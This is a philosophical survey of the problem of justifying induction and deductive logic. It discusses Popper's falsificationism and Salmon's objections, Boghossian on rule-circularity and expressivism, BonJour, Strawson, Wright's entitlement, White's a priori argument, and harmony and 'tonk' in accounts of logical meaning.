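Refutations are rarely conclusive, because scientists can doubt an observation as well as a theory. In 1925 the American physicist Dayton Miller reported an effect that contradicted Einstein's special theory of relativity. Einstein agreed that the result would refute the theory if others confirmed it, but said he would happily bet that it was a mistake. In *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, Frederick (2020) replies on Popper's behalf that scientists can also test observation reports, and can later reject one they had accepted. This keeps the reasoning deductive, but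 a refutation is then only as secure as the observation behind it.

### Salmon's objection about prediction

Salmon's *Rational Prediction* (1981) begins with a boy holding a helium balloon on an aeroplane. A physicist asked him what the balloon would do when the plane accelerated, and the boy thought it would move backwards. The physicist said forwards, a stewardess bet him a miniature bottle of Scotch that he was wrong, and he won. A false prediction could have taught the physicist as much as a true one if he had only wanted to test a theory, but he needed a true one to win the bet.

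Popper's method rules out betting on refuted theories, but infinitely many unrefuted theories always remain, and they make conflicting predictions. "Bread always nourishes" and "bread nourishes until midnight tonight and poisons people after that" both fit everything that anyone has observed. Popper advised preferring the theory that has best survived criticism. Yet he also insisted that a theory's degree of corroboration is only a report on its past performance, because if it indicated anything about future performance it would be inductive. Salmon could not see how it was rational to choose theories for prediction by a standard that supposedly has no bearing on prediction.

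Popper's ally John Watkins answered that a person who has to act should choose the better corroborated theory because there is "nothing else to go on". Salmon pointed out that the person could toss a coin, or choose the theory with fewer letters in it. Watkins presumably meant that there is nothing else *rational* to go on, but they disagreed about whether corroboration is a rational guide. Popper said that he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. Salmon replied that if no method has any justification, we could say the same about the predictions in fortune cookies.

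Norton illustrates the objection with climate science. Climate scientists want governments to act on their forecasts, but they would struggle to persuade anyone if all they could say for the theory behind them was that nobody had refuted it yet.

### The critical rationalists' replies

Popper's followers call their position critical rationalism, and they have answered Salmon in incompatible ways. Musgrave (2006), in *Responses*, separates the act of believing something from the thing believed. If you see what looks like an owl in flight but is really a stuffed pigeon someone has thrown, your belief is false, but it was reasonable to hold if you had no reason to doubt your eyes. Similarly, Musgrave says, it is reasonable to believe a theory for the time being if it has survived serious criticism, even though this does not show that the theory is true or probable. He rejects the traditional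 assumption, which he calls justificationism, that a reason for believing something must also be a reason for thinking it true or likely. Without that assumption, he argues, we need no inductive reasoning. He accepts sceptics' criticisms of our attempts to *prove* our beliefs, but holds that they have given no good criticisms of the beliefs themselves.

This is the best reply to Salmon, but he can still ask why surviving criticism makes it reasonable to believe a theory when having fewer letters does not. If Musgrave answered that theories which survive criticism tend to go on surviving it, he would be using induction. If he offers no answer, he is treating his principle as needing no argument, as a foundationalist would. His standard is also generous. He accepts that a student with a very bad teacher may reasonably come to believe that affirming the consequent, Haack's modus morons, is valid.

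The philosopher David Miller goes further and denies that reasoning ever justifies anything. He thinks we can use it only to criticise, that being rational means being open to criticism, and that rational action requires arguments but no good reasons. *David Miller and Rationality without "Good Reasons"?* rejects this as too radical, even by Popper's and Musgrave's standards. Miller is consistent and concedes everything to Hume, but his position gives little help to someone on the tenth floor who is deciding whether to leave by the stairs or the window. We can criticise choosing the window by citing the law of falling bodies. But somebody who holds an unrefuted rival law, on which people float from today onwards, could dismiss that criticism, and on Miller's view we have no better grounds for our law than they have for theirs.

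Schramm concludes in *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist 'Induction'* that critical rationalists must choose between Miller's version of the view, which leaves the problem of induction unsolved, and Musgrave's, which is a form of inductivism.

Frederick thinks that Popper lapsed into inductivism when he said that reason requires us to act on the best-tested theory. He thinks we are permitted to act on it and equally permitted to act against it, as scientists do when they try to refute it. He cites Galileo, who built a telescope although the best optical theory of the day ruled one out. But testing a theory need not mean acting against it, since the scientist may fully expect it to pass. Frederick also remarks that anyone who wants to refute Galileo's law of free fall can find other ways than jumping out of a window. This is sensible, but the only reason to prefer the other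 ways is that we expect the law to hold.

### What Popper's account leaves for logic

Even if Popper had dealt with induction, he would have relied on deduction to do it. Musgrave says that deductive logic is the only logic critical rationalists have or need. Someone who applied modus morons to Popper's tests would infer from "if the theory is true, the starlight bends" and "the starlight bends" that the theory is true, and would count every successful prediction as a proof. To explain why this is wrong, we need to know which deductive rules are good.

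Miller, in *Machine Guessing I*, treats even the use of rules of inference as conjectural. But criticising a conjecture means deducing something from it that turns out to be false. Suppose we found a case in which modus ponens led from true premises to a false conclusion. We would reason that if the rule were valid there could be no such case, that there is one, and that the rule is therefore invalid. This is modus tollens, and someone who doubts modus ponens has little reason to trust modus tollens. So we can criticise our logical rules one at a time, but not all at once.

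### Whether scepticism about logic undermines itself

A sceptic about logic might conclude, from the circularity of every defence of modus ponens, that nobody can be justified in believing that the rule is valid. Boghossian argues that nobody can comfortably accept this conclusion. He relies on his linking principle, which makes the right to use a rule depend on the possibility of justifying belief in it. The argument then runs as follows:

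1. Nobody can be justified in believing that modus ponens preserves truth.
2. So, by the linking principle, nobody is entitled to use modus ponens.
3. So no belief that rests on deductive reasoning is justified.
4. The belief stated in line 1 rests on deductive reasoning.
5. So the belief stated in line 1 is not justified.

Boghossian says that the sceptical thesis does not look like "a stable platform on which to stand". He does not say that it is false, and the argument could not show that it is false, because an unjustified claim can be true.

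The sceptic can reply that, like the Pyrrhonists, he only borrowed his opponent's standards. In a reductio ad absurdum, we assume a claim without believing it and show that it leads to an absurdity. Here the opponent accepts modus ponens, the ban on circular arguments and the linking principle, and the sceptic shows that these commitments conflict. Sextus held that sceptical arguments can cancel themselves along with the claims they target, as purgative drugs leave the body with what they flush out.

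This reply succeeds, but it limits what the sceptic can claim. A reductio shows that a set of commitments is inconsistent, but not which one to drop. Boghossian drops the ban on circular arguments. Someone else might keep the ban and drop the linking principle, holding that we can be entitled to use a rule even if nobody could justify a belief about it. A sceptic who insists that the opponent must drop the belief in modus ponens is making a claim of his own, and Boghossian can ask what justifies it. A Pyrrhonist makes no such claim and so avoids the charge of self-refutation, but he also hasn't asserted that logic is unjustified.

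### Validity as a matter of accepting norms

It would be silly to ask for evidence that the command "Shut the door" is true. Expressivists think that some sentences that look like statements of fact work in a similar way. An expressivist about logic holds that a person who says Q follows from P is expressing acceptance of a system of norms, or rules of conduct, that permits inferring Q from P, rather than describing a relation between P and Q. On this view, the sceptic is right that nobody can justify the claim that modus ponens is valid, but this does no harm because a person who calls modus ponens valid isn't stating a fact.

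Boghossian's objection adapts one that the American philosopher W. V. Quine made against the idea that logic is true by convention. There are infinitely many valid inferences, so the norms have to be general. One norm, for example, might permit us to infer a third sentence from two others whenever the three fit the pattern of modus ponens. To find out whether this norm permits us to infer "the picnic is off" from "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the picnic is off", we apply it to these three sentences by universal instantiation. We see that they fit the pattern, and conclude by modus ponens that the inference is permissible. So what the norms permit depends on what follows from them, whereas the expressivist had hoped to explain what follows from what in terms of what the norms permit.

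Boghossian's point concerns what the norm permits, whether or not anyone consults it. An expressivist therefore doesn't answer it by saying, as most philosophers say about Carroll's Tortoise, that people make the inference without deducing anything from a written norm. That is surely how people reason, but it only describes their habits.

A different proposal applies expressivism to justification instead of to the facts of logic. Boghossian takes it from the American philosopher Allan Gibbard. On this view, calling a belief justified expresses acceptance of norms that permit it. Since nearly everyone accepts norms that permit belief in modus ponens, nearly everyone can call that belief justified. Gibbard also avoids the crude relativism on which every belief is as justified as its opposite, because nobody accepts norms that permit believing just anything.

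Boghossian tests Gibbard's expressivism about justification on a man who believes that a spaceship is following the comet Hale-Bopp and will come down to collect him. If the man is missing some facts, or reasons badly from norms he shares with us, we can ask him to rely on our reasoning. But his most basic norms may differ from ours. Gibbard says that when we call his belief unjustified, we express our norms and demand that he accept them. The man can make the same demand of us, and bullies make demands too. The expressivist may answer that our norms are unconditional, meaning that they apply to people whether or not they accept them. Boghossian then asks what right we have to hold such norms if nothing makes them more correct than the man's.

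Gibbard's defenders can call this question unfair because it asks for a fact outside all norms, and they deny that there is one. They will add that when we call our norms better than the man's, we are again expressing our norms. This reply is consistent, but the man and the counter-inductivist can make it too. Boghossian admits that a realist, who thinks there are facts about which norms are correct, would be no better at persuading either of them. The realist's advantage is that he can coherently think they are mistaken. To be justified in thinking so, he also needs some way of knowing which norms are correct, and any argument for them will use the norms in dispute.

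## The view that some principles are justified without argument

If every argument for a basic norm uses that norm, a defender of logic or induction can reply that basic norms don't need an argument. Aristotle made an early reply of this kind in his *Posterior Analytics*. He described two groups who assumed that we know only what we have demonstrated. One group concluded that nobody knows anything, because the premises of a demonstration need demonstrating too. The other thought that everything could be demonstrated by circular demonstration. Aristotle objected that a circular demonstration shows only that a thing is so if it is so, and that anyone could prove anything that way. He agreed with the first group that demonstrations cannot go back forever, and concluded that people must know the starting points without demonstration.

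In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle applied this view to the principle of non-contradiction, that nothing can have and lack the same feature at the same time and in the same respect. He thought that demanding a demonstration of it showed a lack of education. He argued that a person who denies the principle already relies on it if he utters a word and means one thing by it rather than the opposite. He compared arguing with someone who refuses to say anything meaningful to arguing with a vegetable.

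Aristotle concluded only that if people know anything by demonstration, they know some things without it. A sceptic can accept that and still deny that people know anything. To explain how people reach the starting points of demonstration, Aristotle said that perceptions leave memories, memories build up into experience, and from experience the mind comes to grasp what is universal. He called this process *epagoge*, which translators render as "induction". If the process justifies the starting points, they rest on a step from cases to generalisations. If it only explains how people come to have them, we still need to know what justifies them.

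### Seeing that a conclusion follows

The American philosopher Laurence BonJour argued in *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998) that we can simply see that some inferences are good. Such an insight is a priori, meaning that its justification does not come from experience. His main argument is that we cannot do without a priori justification. Whenever we infer something we have not observed, we rely on a link between our observations and the conclusion. Observation alone cannot justify this link, since the conclusion goes beyond what we observed. So unless we have some a priori reason to accept such links, we have no reason to believe anything beyond what we directly observe. Arguments against a priori justification also rely on such links.

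This shows that we need a priori justification to have reasons for our conclusions, but not that we have it. In a passage quoted in Besson's *Knowledge of Logical Generality and the Possibility of Deductive Reasoning* (2019), BonJour says that on careful reflection he can "see or grasp or apprehend" that a conclusion must be true if the premises are, and that this insight is "direct and immediate". Boghossian objects that nobody has explained what this faculty is or how it produces knowledge, so "intuition" only names the mystery. BonJour's defenders can answer that people reasonably trusted their eyes long before anybody understood optics. But we can understand how a loaf of bread might affect our eyes, while it is unclear how the validity of modus ponens could affect anything.

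Some philosophers appeal instead to the fact that we cannot conceive of a counterexample to modus ponens. Boghossian thinks that this inability comes from logical reasoning, not from trying to picture a counterexample and failing. When we say that we cannot conceive of a married bachelor, we have reasoned that a bachelor is an unmarried man, that an unmarried man is unmarried, and that there can therefore be no married bachelors. If he is right, our inability to conceive of a counterexample depends on the rules it was supposed to support.

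Boghossian also argues that the appeal to rational insight is circular. He thinks it implausible that we have a separate insight into each inference, so the insight must be that every inference of the modus ponens form is valid. But we would need modus ponens to apply this general claim to the child's inference about the picnic, just as we did to apply the expressivist's norms.

Besson replies that noticing that an inference fits a pattern is not reasoning from premises to a conclusion. We can tell that "Brutus killed Caesar" and "Oswald killed Kennedy" have the same structure without deriving it. She also doubts that the general principle has to come first. She cites the American philosopher Nelson Goodman, who held that we justify general rules by their fit with particular inferences we accept, and drop a rule that gives unacceptable ones. Besson's reply seems right, and it removes the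 circle. But recognising an inference's form is different from recognising that the form is a good one, since a person who trusts modus morons can recognise its pattern just as easily.

People also disagree about what is evident. Boghossian gives Euclid's parallel postulate as an example of a claim that many people long found self-evident. It implies that only one line through a given point is parallel to a given line. In the nineteenth century mathematicians worked out consistent geometries in which the postulate is false, and physicists now use such a geometry to describe space. BonJour accepted that an apparent insight can be mistaken and thought that further reflection could correct it. That is a fair answer if the mistakes are occasional, but it doesn't help when two people reflect carefully and still disagree, because each will regard the other's insight as merely apparent.

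### BonJour's a priori case for induction

BonJour used rational insight to defend induction as well as logic. Henderson points out that even if Hume was right that no demonstrative reasoning shows that the next loaf will nourish us, there could still be an a priori argument that it very likely will. BonJour tried to give such an argument in two steps, and David Armstrong and John Foster defended similar ones.

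Suppose a coin lands heads twenty times in a row. If it were fair, the chance of this would be less than one in a million, so the run needs an explanation. Saying that the coin always lands heads wouldn't explain it, since that only describes a longer run. We need something that makes the coin land heads, such as a bias. Similarly, BonJour argued, when every piece of copper we test conducts electricity, something in nature must make copper conduct.

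The second step is to choose among the possible explanations. Copper may have a stable nature that makes it conduct, or a law may make it conduct only until midnight tonight. BonJour held that the best explanation is the straightforward one, in which the observed pattern also holds in unobserved cases. If 70 of 100 tosses have landed heads, for example, the best explanation is that the coin has a 70 per cent chance of landing heads on any toss.

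Critics have attacked both steps. Philosophers who follow Hume about laws think that a law is only a regularity, so they deny that regularities need anything deeper to explain them. The argument also relies on inference to the best explanation, the rule that we should infer that the best explanation of our evidence is probably true. Armstrong thought that if this was not rational, nothing was. But some philosophers regard induction as a special case of inference to the best explanation, and if they are right, BonJour's argument uses the kind of inference it is meant to justify.

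The second step faces the more serious difficulty. The midnight law explains everything we have observed, so we need a reason to consider it a worse explanation. Foster's reason is that a law restricted to one period is more mysterious than one that holds at all times. Most people will agree. But to conclude that the midnight law is less likely to be true, we have to assume that the world tends not to be mysterious in that way, which the counter-inductivist will not grant. BonJour could reply that we also see this by rational insight. He would then be claiming insight into which of several possible worlds is likely to be ours, which is far more ambitious than claiming to see that a valid inference is valid.

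### Strawson on what "reasonable" means

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson thought no such insight was needed, because the request for a general justification of induction was confused. In *Introduction to Logical Theory* (1952), he suggested that people who make the request often want to be shown that induction is really a kind of deduction, which it is not. Ordinarily, when we ask whether someone's generalisation is justified, we want to know how many cases they have examined and how varied the cases were. If the answer is satisfactory, the generalisation is justified.

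Strawson compared induction with the law. We can find out whether parking on a certain street is legal by looking up the regulations, but it makes no sense to ask whether the legal system as a whole is legal, because there is no further law to consult. Likewise, he thought, we can ask whether a particular inductive inference is reasonable but not whether induction itself is. He held that it is analytic, meaning true because of what the words mean, that a reasonable person believes things in proportion to the strength of the evidence, and that the evidence for a generalisation is stronger the more numerous and varied its favourable cases are. On his view, someone has not understood the word "reasonable" if they grant that all bread so far has nourished people, have no special reason to distrust this loaf, and still ask whether it is reasonable to expect this loaf to nourish.

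Henderson quotes a remark by Ludwig Wittgenstein that supports Strawson. Wittgenstein asked what information would convince someone who says that information about the past could never convince him about the future: "If these are not grounds, then what are grounds?" The sceptic cannot easily answer, since nobody can observe the future.

BonJour objected that we want to know whether our inductive conclusions are likely to be true, and that meeting our usual standards does not establish this. Strawson himself allowed that whether induction will keep succeeding is a factual question, separate from whether it is rational. Hume was worried about the factual question, and facts about what "reasonable" means do not settle it. A community of counter-inductivists could use the word for beliefs formed in their way. They would be right about what their word means, just as we are about ours, and they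 would still expect the sun not to rise. In Strawson's comparison, we cannot ask whether the legal system is legal, but we can ask whether it is just, and he did not answer the corresponding question about induction.

### Hinges and entitlement

In notes from his last years, which his editors published as *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein observed that when we investigate one thing, we don't question others. A historian who wants to know when a medieval charter was sealed examines the wax and the handwriting, but doesn't check that the earth existed at the time. Wittgenstein compared the propositions we don't question to the hinges of a door: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." If the historian doubted that the earth existed in the Middle Ages, the wax and the handwriting could not be evidence of the charter's date.

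That is a good description of inquiry, but it doesn't show that anyone has a right to their hinges. The British philosopher Crispin Wright tried to show this in *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free?)* (2004). He argued that we can be entitled to rely on an assumption if we have no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would depend on further assumptions that are no more secure. For example, someone who wonders whether her eyes are working can ask a friend, but then she has to rely on her ears. If she insists on testing every sense before using any, she will never find out anything. Wright thought it reasonable for her to use her senses without testing them all first. He described the right attitude toward such assumptions as trust rather than belief, and according to Henderson he included the uniformity of nature among the assumptions we are entitled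 to accept.

Wright's position is attractive because every investigation, including a sceptic's, takes something for granted. Forbidding all unearned trust would rule out inquiry altogether, and it would be odd to call people unreasonable for failing to do what nobody could do.

Salmon thought that defending induction by means of unjustifiable postulates made scientific method "a matter of faith". The charge has force because people can choose different postulates. Russell proposed five as the basis of inductive reasoning, whereas the American philosopher Arthur Burks thought that there were several possible sets, each going with a different inductive method. Wright's conditions do not obviously favour one set over the others. A counter-inductivist assumes that past patterns will break. By his own way of weighing evidence, he has no sufficient reason to think this assumption false, and he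 can't justify it from anything more secure. Wright can reply that *we* have plenty of evidence against the assumption, which is true, but we weigh that evidence by induction.

Even if we set rival postulates aside, our own postulates raise a problem. Wright called it "leaching", because the lack of evidence for an assumption seems to seep into the beliefs that depend on it. Suppose the historian concludes that King John sealed the charter in 1215. This entails that the earth existed in 1215, and a claim cannot be more probable than something it entails. So if she is 99 per cent confident in her conclusion, she must be at least 99 per cent confident that the earth existed then. She has no independent evidence for this, so she seems to have no right to be so confident in her conclusion either.

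One answer is that her entitlement also gives her a right to be very confident about the age of the earth, which would remove the problem with the arithmetic. But Wright introduced trust as something we may have without evidence because we cannot do without it, and needing an assumption doesn't make it 99 per cent likely. If trust gives us only permission to proceed, it is too weak to support the historian's confidence.

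### Which beliefs are reasonable by default

Defenders of unargued principles also have to say which principles qualify. Schechter and Enoch (2006), in *Meaning and Justification*, agree that people can be justified in using modus ponens without having a justification to offer. But they think philosophers still need to explain why we are justified in using modus ponens and not in affirming the consequent, or why inference to the best explanation is a good method and "Inference to the Third Worst Explanation" is not. It would be strange if some rules were justified and others weren't, with nothing general to explain the difference.

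Boghossian makes a similar demand of the claim that belief in the validity of modus ponens is "default reasonable", meaning that it is reasonable to hold unless something tells against it, even though nothing supports it. He is willing to accept that some beliefs have this status, perhaps including our beliefs about what we ourselves are thinking. He examines several explanations of why a belief might have it:

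- **Everything else the person believes presupposes it.** On this proposal nobody could justify or refute the belief without already relying on it. But different people build on different assumptions. If somebody took the denial of the principle of non-contradiction as basic, it would be reasonable for that person by default.
- **The person finds it self-evident.** This has the same defect, since a person may find almost anything self-evident. Requiring that the belief really *be* self-evident would help only if we could tell such beliefs from those that, like the parallel postulate, merely seemed so.
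- **Nobody could have one of the concepts in it without holding it.** Boghossian thinks this would be a good explanation, because it makes no sense to ask people to justify a belief before they hold it if they need it in order to understand it. But the child with the picnic understands "if" without having the concept of validity, so nobody needs the belief that modus ponens is valid in order to understand "if".

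The last case leaves open the possibility that understanding "if" requires *reasoning* by modus ponens, and Boghossian builds his own account of entitlement on that idea. His argument does not rule out every explanation, since he considers only the proposals he knows of. It does shift the burden of proof, because someone who calls a belief reasonable by default but cannot say why has no answer to a person who makes the same claim for the snow rule.

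### Indispensability

Schechter and Enoch offer their own explanation. They think that some projects, unlike learning to juggle, are rationally obligatory. Trying to understand the world is a plausible example, because a person who did not care about understanding anything would be failing as a rational being. If such a project cannot succeed without a certain basic method, we are justified in using that method. Inference to the third worst explanation fails this test because we can understand the world without it.

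This proposal meets Boghossian's demand better than the others, because what a project needs does not depend on what anyone finds obvious. It also explains why we are not justified in believing whatever would be useful. Schechter and Enoch distinguish the kind of justification that knowledge requires from the reason you have to believe something when somebody reliably promises you a lot of money for believing it. The promise does not provide the kind that knowledge requires, because reason does not oblige us to try to get rich.

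But needing a method does not seem to be a reason to think it accurate. A sailor adrift without water has to find land to survive, and he may be rationally required to try. If his only map is a child's drawing, he has a good reason to steer by it, since he will certainly die if he does nothing. That gives him no more reason to think the drawing is accurate, even if his project is obligatory rather than optional. Schechter and Enoch can reply that they are explaining why it is rational to use a method, and that demanding evidence of its accuracy would bring back the circularity. In that case their account is close to the pragmatic defence of induction, on which induction is our best bet whether or not it is likely to work.

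It is also doubtful that any particular method is indispensable. To understand the world we need *some* way of going beyond what we have observed. A person who always prefers laws that change at midnight tonight has one too, and if the world did change at midnight, she would understand it better than we would. We rely on our own method when we conclude that hers won't succeed in the actual world.

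### White's independent support for induction

In *The Problem of the Problem of Induction*, Roger White (2015) asked what the sceptic's argument against induction was supposed to be, whereas philosophers usually assume that the argument is good and look for a reply. He found several versions of it underwhelming. Sceptics often point out that we cannot convince a counter-inductivist. Builes remarks in *The Ineffability of Induction* that we may not be able to convince a flat-earther that the earth is round either, and nobody thinks we should therefore stop believing it.

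White thought one version of the sceptical argument was disturbing. It relies on the principle that if you consider whether the method behind a belief is reliable, and you are not justified in thinking that it is, then you are not justified in the belief. This principle does not apply to the child who avoids candles, because the child has never considered the matter, but it applies to everyone who has read Hume. The sceptic adds that neither using induction nor anything else can justify us in thinking that induction is reliable. White accepted the principle, and so accepted that induction needs support, but he thought we can find that support without using induction.

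Barnett and Li, in *Fool Me Once*, explain White's argument through a story in which we are apprentice demons whose job is to make induction fail. We control one thing, such as whether the sun rises, so we have to write a sequence of 0s and 1s that an inductive reasoner will get wrong as we reveal it digit by digit. If we write 01010101, she soon spots the pattern. If we jumble the digits, she finds no pattern and makes no prediction, so she is not wrong. We could write a few 0s to tempt her, switch to 1s, and repeat this, but she will eventually notice the larger pattern. Sequences that repeatedly mislead her seem rare compared with those that reward her. White then applied the principle of indifference, according to which we should give possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. If every sequence is equally probable, it seems that induction is more likely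 to be reliable than not, and that we can know this without making any observations.

White's argument is ingenious, but it fails. Barnett and Li ask us to imagine a fair roulette wheel, half red and half black, on which every sequence of colours is equally probable. If White were right, a gambler could expect to make money by betting inductively, and she can't. Suppose she has seen some spins and predicts red next. For every possible sequence in which the next spin is red, exactly one other sequence differs only in having black there, so she is as likely to be wrong as right, whatever method she uses.

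White's argument seemed convincing, Barnett and Li suggest, because induction is "shy", meaning that it stops making predictions after it has failed. They invent an even shyer method called Fool Me Once, which predicts 0 until a 1 appears and then makes no more predictions. Suppose that it gains a point for each correct prediction and loses one for each mistake. On sequences of three digits, it scores as follows:

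| Sequence begins | Number of sequences | Score on each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1 |
| 01 | 2 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | +1 |
| 000 | 1 | +3 |

Fool Me Once loses at most one point on any sequence, and it gains three on one of them. But it loses a point on half of the eight sequences, and its total over all of them is zero. White noticed that induction rarely leads to disaster, but he overlooked how many small losses there are.

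The gambler's problem is quite general. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, Schurz (2019) accepts White's reliability principle and proves that, if all sequences are equally probable, every method of making yes-or-no predictions, including induction and counter-induction, has the same chance of any given success rate as guessing by tossing a fair coin.

*Some Questions about the Problem of the Problem of Induction* (Cariani 2015) raises the possibility that reasoning from indifference is justified by default even if induction is not. That would make matters worse for induction, because anyone who began by treating all sequences of sunrises and failures as equally probable would have to regard ten thousand sunrises as no evidence about tomorrow. To learn from experience, a person must start by thinking that some sequences are more probable than others. A defender of induction therefore needs either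 a reason to favour the orderly sequences or an entitlement to favour them without a reason.

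## The view that the meaning of logical words justifies logic

Our entitlement to use logic is easier to defend if we can explain where it comes from, and several philosophers have suggested that it comes from understanding logical words. On their view, nobody understands "if" without reasoning by modus ponens, so anyone who understands it is already entitled to reason that way. That person can then use modus ponens to prove that modus ponens is valid, and the circularity of the proof does no harm.

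### Explaining a rule and persuading a doubter

Dummett thought that critics of the truth-table proof had misunderstood its purpose. He distinguished "suasive" arguments, which aim to persuade someone who doubts the conclusion, from "explanatory" arguments, which aim to show people who already accept the conclusion why it is true. An astronomer who explains the tides by the pull of the moon is not trying to convince us that there are tides, so some of her evidence about the pull can come from the tides themselves.

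In a passage that Boghossian quotes, Dummett concedes that a rule-circular proof cannot persuade someone who doubts the rule. But a philosopher who is puzzled about our right to reason by modus ponens does not seriously doubt that it is valid, and wants only "an explanation of its being true". A proof that uses the rule may supply one. Dummett thought induction was different because its defenders do have to persuade doubters.

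Haack replied that deduction needs a persuasive argument too. According to Varzi, she argued that if we needed no persuading just because we already believe in deduction, any belief that everybody held would be equally justified. She added that people who reason by modus morons could give a circular explanation too. Varzi extends this point to rival systems of logic, whose defenders could each explain their own principles.

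Dummett could reply that if we are not trying to persuade a doubter, we can use our knowledge that modus morons is invalid, and say that its defenders' explanation fails at the last step. They will say the same about our explanation, but Dummett is not trying to convince them. However, this reply assumes that we know which rules are valid, and the philosopher was puzzled about what entitles us to think so. Dummett therefore still needs to explain why we may start from modus ponens.

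### Boghossian's argument from meaning

Boghossian tries to supply this explanation. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. A logical word means what it does because of some of the inferences that people make with it.
2. For "if", these inferences include modus ponens.
3. If a rule fixes the meaning of a person's word in this way, she is entitled to infer by the rule without first justifying it.
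4. So anyone who understands "if" is entitled to use modus ponens.
5. A rule-circular argument can justify a person in believing that a rule is valid, provided that the rule fixes a meaning for her.
6. So the truth-table proof can justify us in believing that modus ponens is valid.

Line 1 expresses a view called conceptual-role semantics. Boghossian accepts it because something must give "if" its meaning, and he can't see what else could. He admits that its defenders have not yet worked out which inferences fix a word's meaning and which merely use it. Line 3 does not require the person to know that the rule fixes a meaning, so the child who works out that the picnic is off can satisfy it.

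The most important step is line 3. Boghossian supports it by pointing out that without the disposition to reason by modus ponens, nobody could have any thoughts involving "if", including the thought that modus ponens might be unjustified. He concludes that there is no serious question whether we are entitled to that disposition. Schechter and Enoch reply that even if we have to accept a method before we can ask whether it is justified, it may still need a justification once we can ask. This seems right. Children have to trust their parents before they can wonder whether their parents are trustworthy, but that doesn't show that their parents are trustworthy.

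### Tonk

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented a word, "tonk", that poses a problem for the view that rules can give words their meanings. Its first rule lets us infer "A tonk B" from "A", and its second lets us infer "B" from "A tonk B". For example, from "it is raining" we may infer "it is raining tonk pigs can fly", and from that we may infer "pigs can fly". Since "A" and "B" can be any sentences, the two rules together let us infer any claim from any other.

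If rules fix meanings, and rules that fix meanings need no justification, a person who uses "tonk" seems entitled to infer anything from anything. She can also give a rule-circular defence of her rules. Crispin Wright put one to Boghossian, which runs:

1. "P tonk Q" is true if and only if "P" is true tonk "Q" is true.
2. Suppose that P.
3. So "P" is true.
4. So "P" is true tonk "Q" is true.
5. So "P tonk Q" is true.
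6. So P tonk Q.
7. So if P, then P tonk Q.

Line 1 is meant to give the meaning of "tonk", as we might explain "and" by saying that "P and Q" is true if and only if "P" is true and "Q" is true. Line 4 uses the rule that the argument defends. Like Giaquinto's rule about white snow, the rule for "tonk" is a bad rule that can be defended by the same kind of argument as modus ponens.

Boghossian's proviso in line 5 of his argument excludes "tonk" because its two rules do not fix a meaning. We can check this by trying to write a truth-table that makes both rules valid:

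| A | B | For the rule from "A" to "A tonk B", "A tonk B" must be | For the rule from "A tonk B" to "B", "A tonk B" must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true or false |
| true | false | true | false |
| false | true | true or false | true or false |
| false | false | true or false | false |

In the second row "A tonk B" would have to be both true and false, so there is no such table. The proviso also excludes the snow rule, because we already know what "all snow is white" means, and being able to infer it from any proposition is not part of that meaning.

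The proviso excludes every invalid rule, because Boghossian counts a rule as fixing a meaning only if some meaning makes it valid. So a person can't tell whether she satisfies the proviso just by noticing that she reasons by a rule and seems to understand her own words. The tonk user may think she understands "tonk", and we have to use logic to reason about the table and show her that she doesn't. Boghossian can accept this because he never claimed that his argument would persuade a sceptic. He claims that if modus ponens does fix the meaning of "if", we are justified in believing that it is valid.

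### Harmony

Logicians have a more general explanation of what is wrong with "tonk". In 1934 the German logician Gerhard Gentzen divided the rules for each logical word into introduction rules, which we use to infer a sentence containing the word, and elimination rules, which we use to infer something from such a sentence. We introduce "and" by inferring "A and B" from "A" and "B", and eliminate it by inferring "A", or "B", from "A and B". Gentzen thought of introduction rules as definitions and elimination rules as their consequences. Dummett called a good fit between the two kinds of rule "harmony".

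The rules for "and" are in harmony because we can infer from "A and B" only what we needed to infer it. The rules for "tonk" are not, because they let us infer "A tonk B" from "A" and then "B" from "A tonk B". Prior had in effect combined an introduction rule for "or" with an elimination rule for "and".

The introduction rule for "if" is conditional proof, which lets us infer "if A, then B" when we can derive "B" from the supposition that A. The elimination rule is modus ponens. Suppose Anna works out, from what she knows about her friends, that the picnic will be off if it rains. Later she sees rain and concludes by modus ponens that the picnic is off. She could have concluded this without the conditional, by starting her original derivation from the fact that it is raining. So modus ponens doesn't let her conclude anything she couldn't already derive without it.

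Suppose that Anna uses modus morons as her elimination rule instead. She hears that the picnic is off and concludes that it is raining. But her derivation went from rain to the cancelled picnic, and nothing in it leads from the cancelled picnic to rain. This mismatch lets her prove anything, even without a truth-table. For example, from "pigs can fly" she can derive "either it is raining or it isn't", because that is always true. By conditional proof, if pigs can fly, then either it is raining or it isn't. Since either it is raining or it isn't, she can conclude by modus morons that pigs can fly. She can prove any other sentence in the same way.

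Harmony answers part of Haack's challenge, because it distinguishes modus ponens from modus morons. Haack accepted the argument, but she noticed that its proponents had put quotation marks around "consequence" when they called an elimination rule a consequence of an introduction rule. She took this as a sign that they knew the idea still needed explaining. Her point is fair, because we wanted to know why some rules take us from claims to their real consequences and others do not. If we use our own rules to decide what follows from an introduction rule, we are using the logic we are trying to justify.

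Harmony also depends on which introduction rule we start from. Someone might use "if A, then B" to mean what we mean by "if B, then A". He would introduce it by deriving "A" from "B", and modus morons would then be valid and in harmony with his introduction rule. So modus morons is a mistake only for people who use "if" with its usual introduction rule. This supports the idea that the rules for a word have to be judged together. But logicians disagree about how to define harmony. An agreed definition could settle disputes such as whether we may always infer "A" from "not not A", though some logicians doubt that harmony alone should settle them.

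### Words that bring bad inferences with them

Dummett gave a more troubling example than "tonk". "Boche" is an old insult for Germans. To have the concept, it seems, one must be willing to infer from "Hans is German" that he is boche, and from "Hans is boche" that he is cruel. But learning a word doesn't entitle anyone to think that Germans are cruel. Boghossian had once held that the rules for a genuine concept must preserve truth, which would mean that "boche" expresses no concept. In Boghossian and Williamson's *Blind Reasoning*, he gave up this view because racists who use such words plainly express complete thoughts.

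Requiring the rules to preserve truth would not be enough. Boghossian invented the word "flurg". From "x is an elliptic curve" we may infer "x is flurg", and from "x is flurg" we may infer "x corresponds to a modular form". Mathematicians have proved that every elliptic curve of the relevant kind does correspond to a modular form, which is another kind of mathematical object. So the rules for "flurg" never lead from truth to falsehood, but people who had introduced the word before there was a proof would not have been entitled to believe the theorem.

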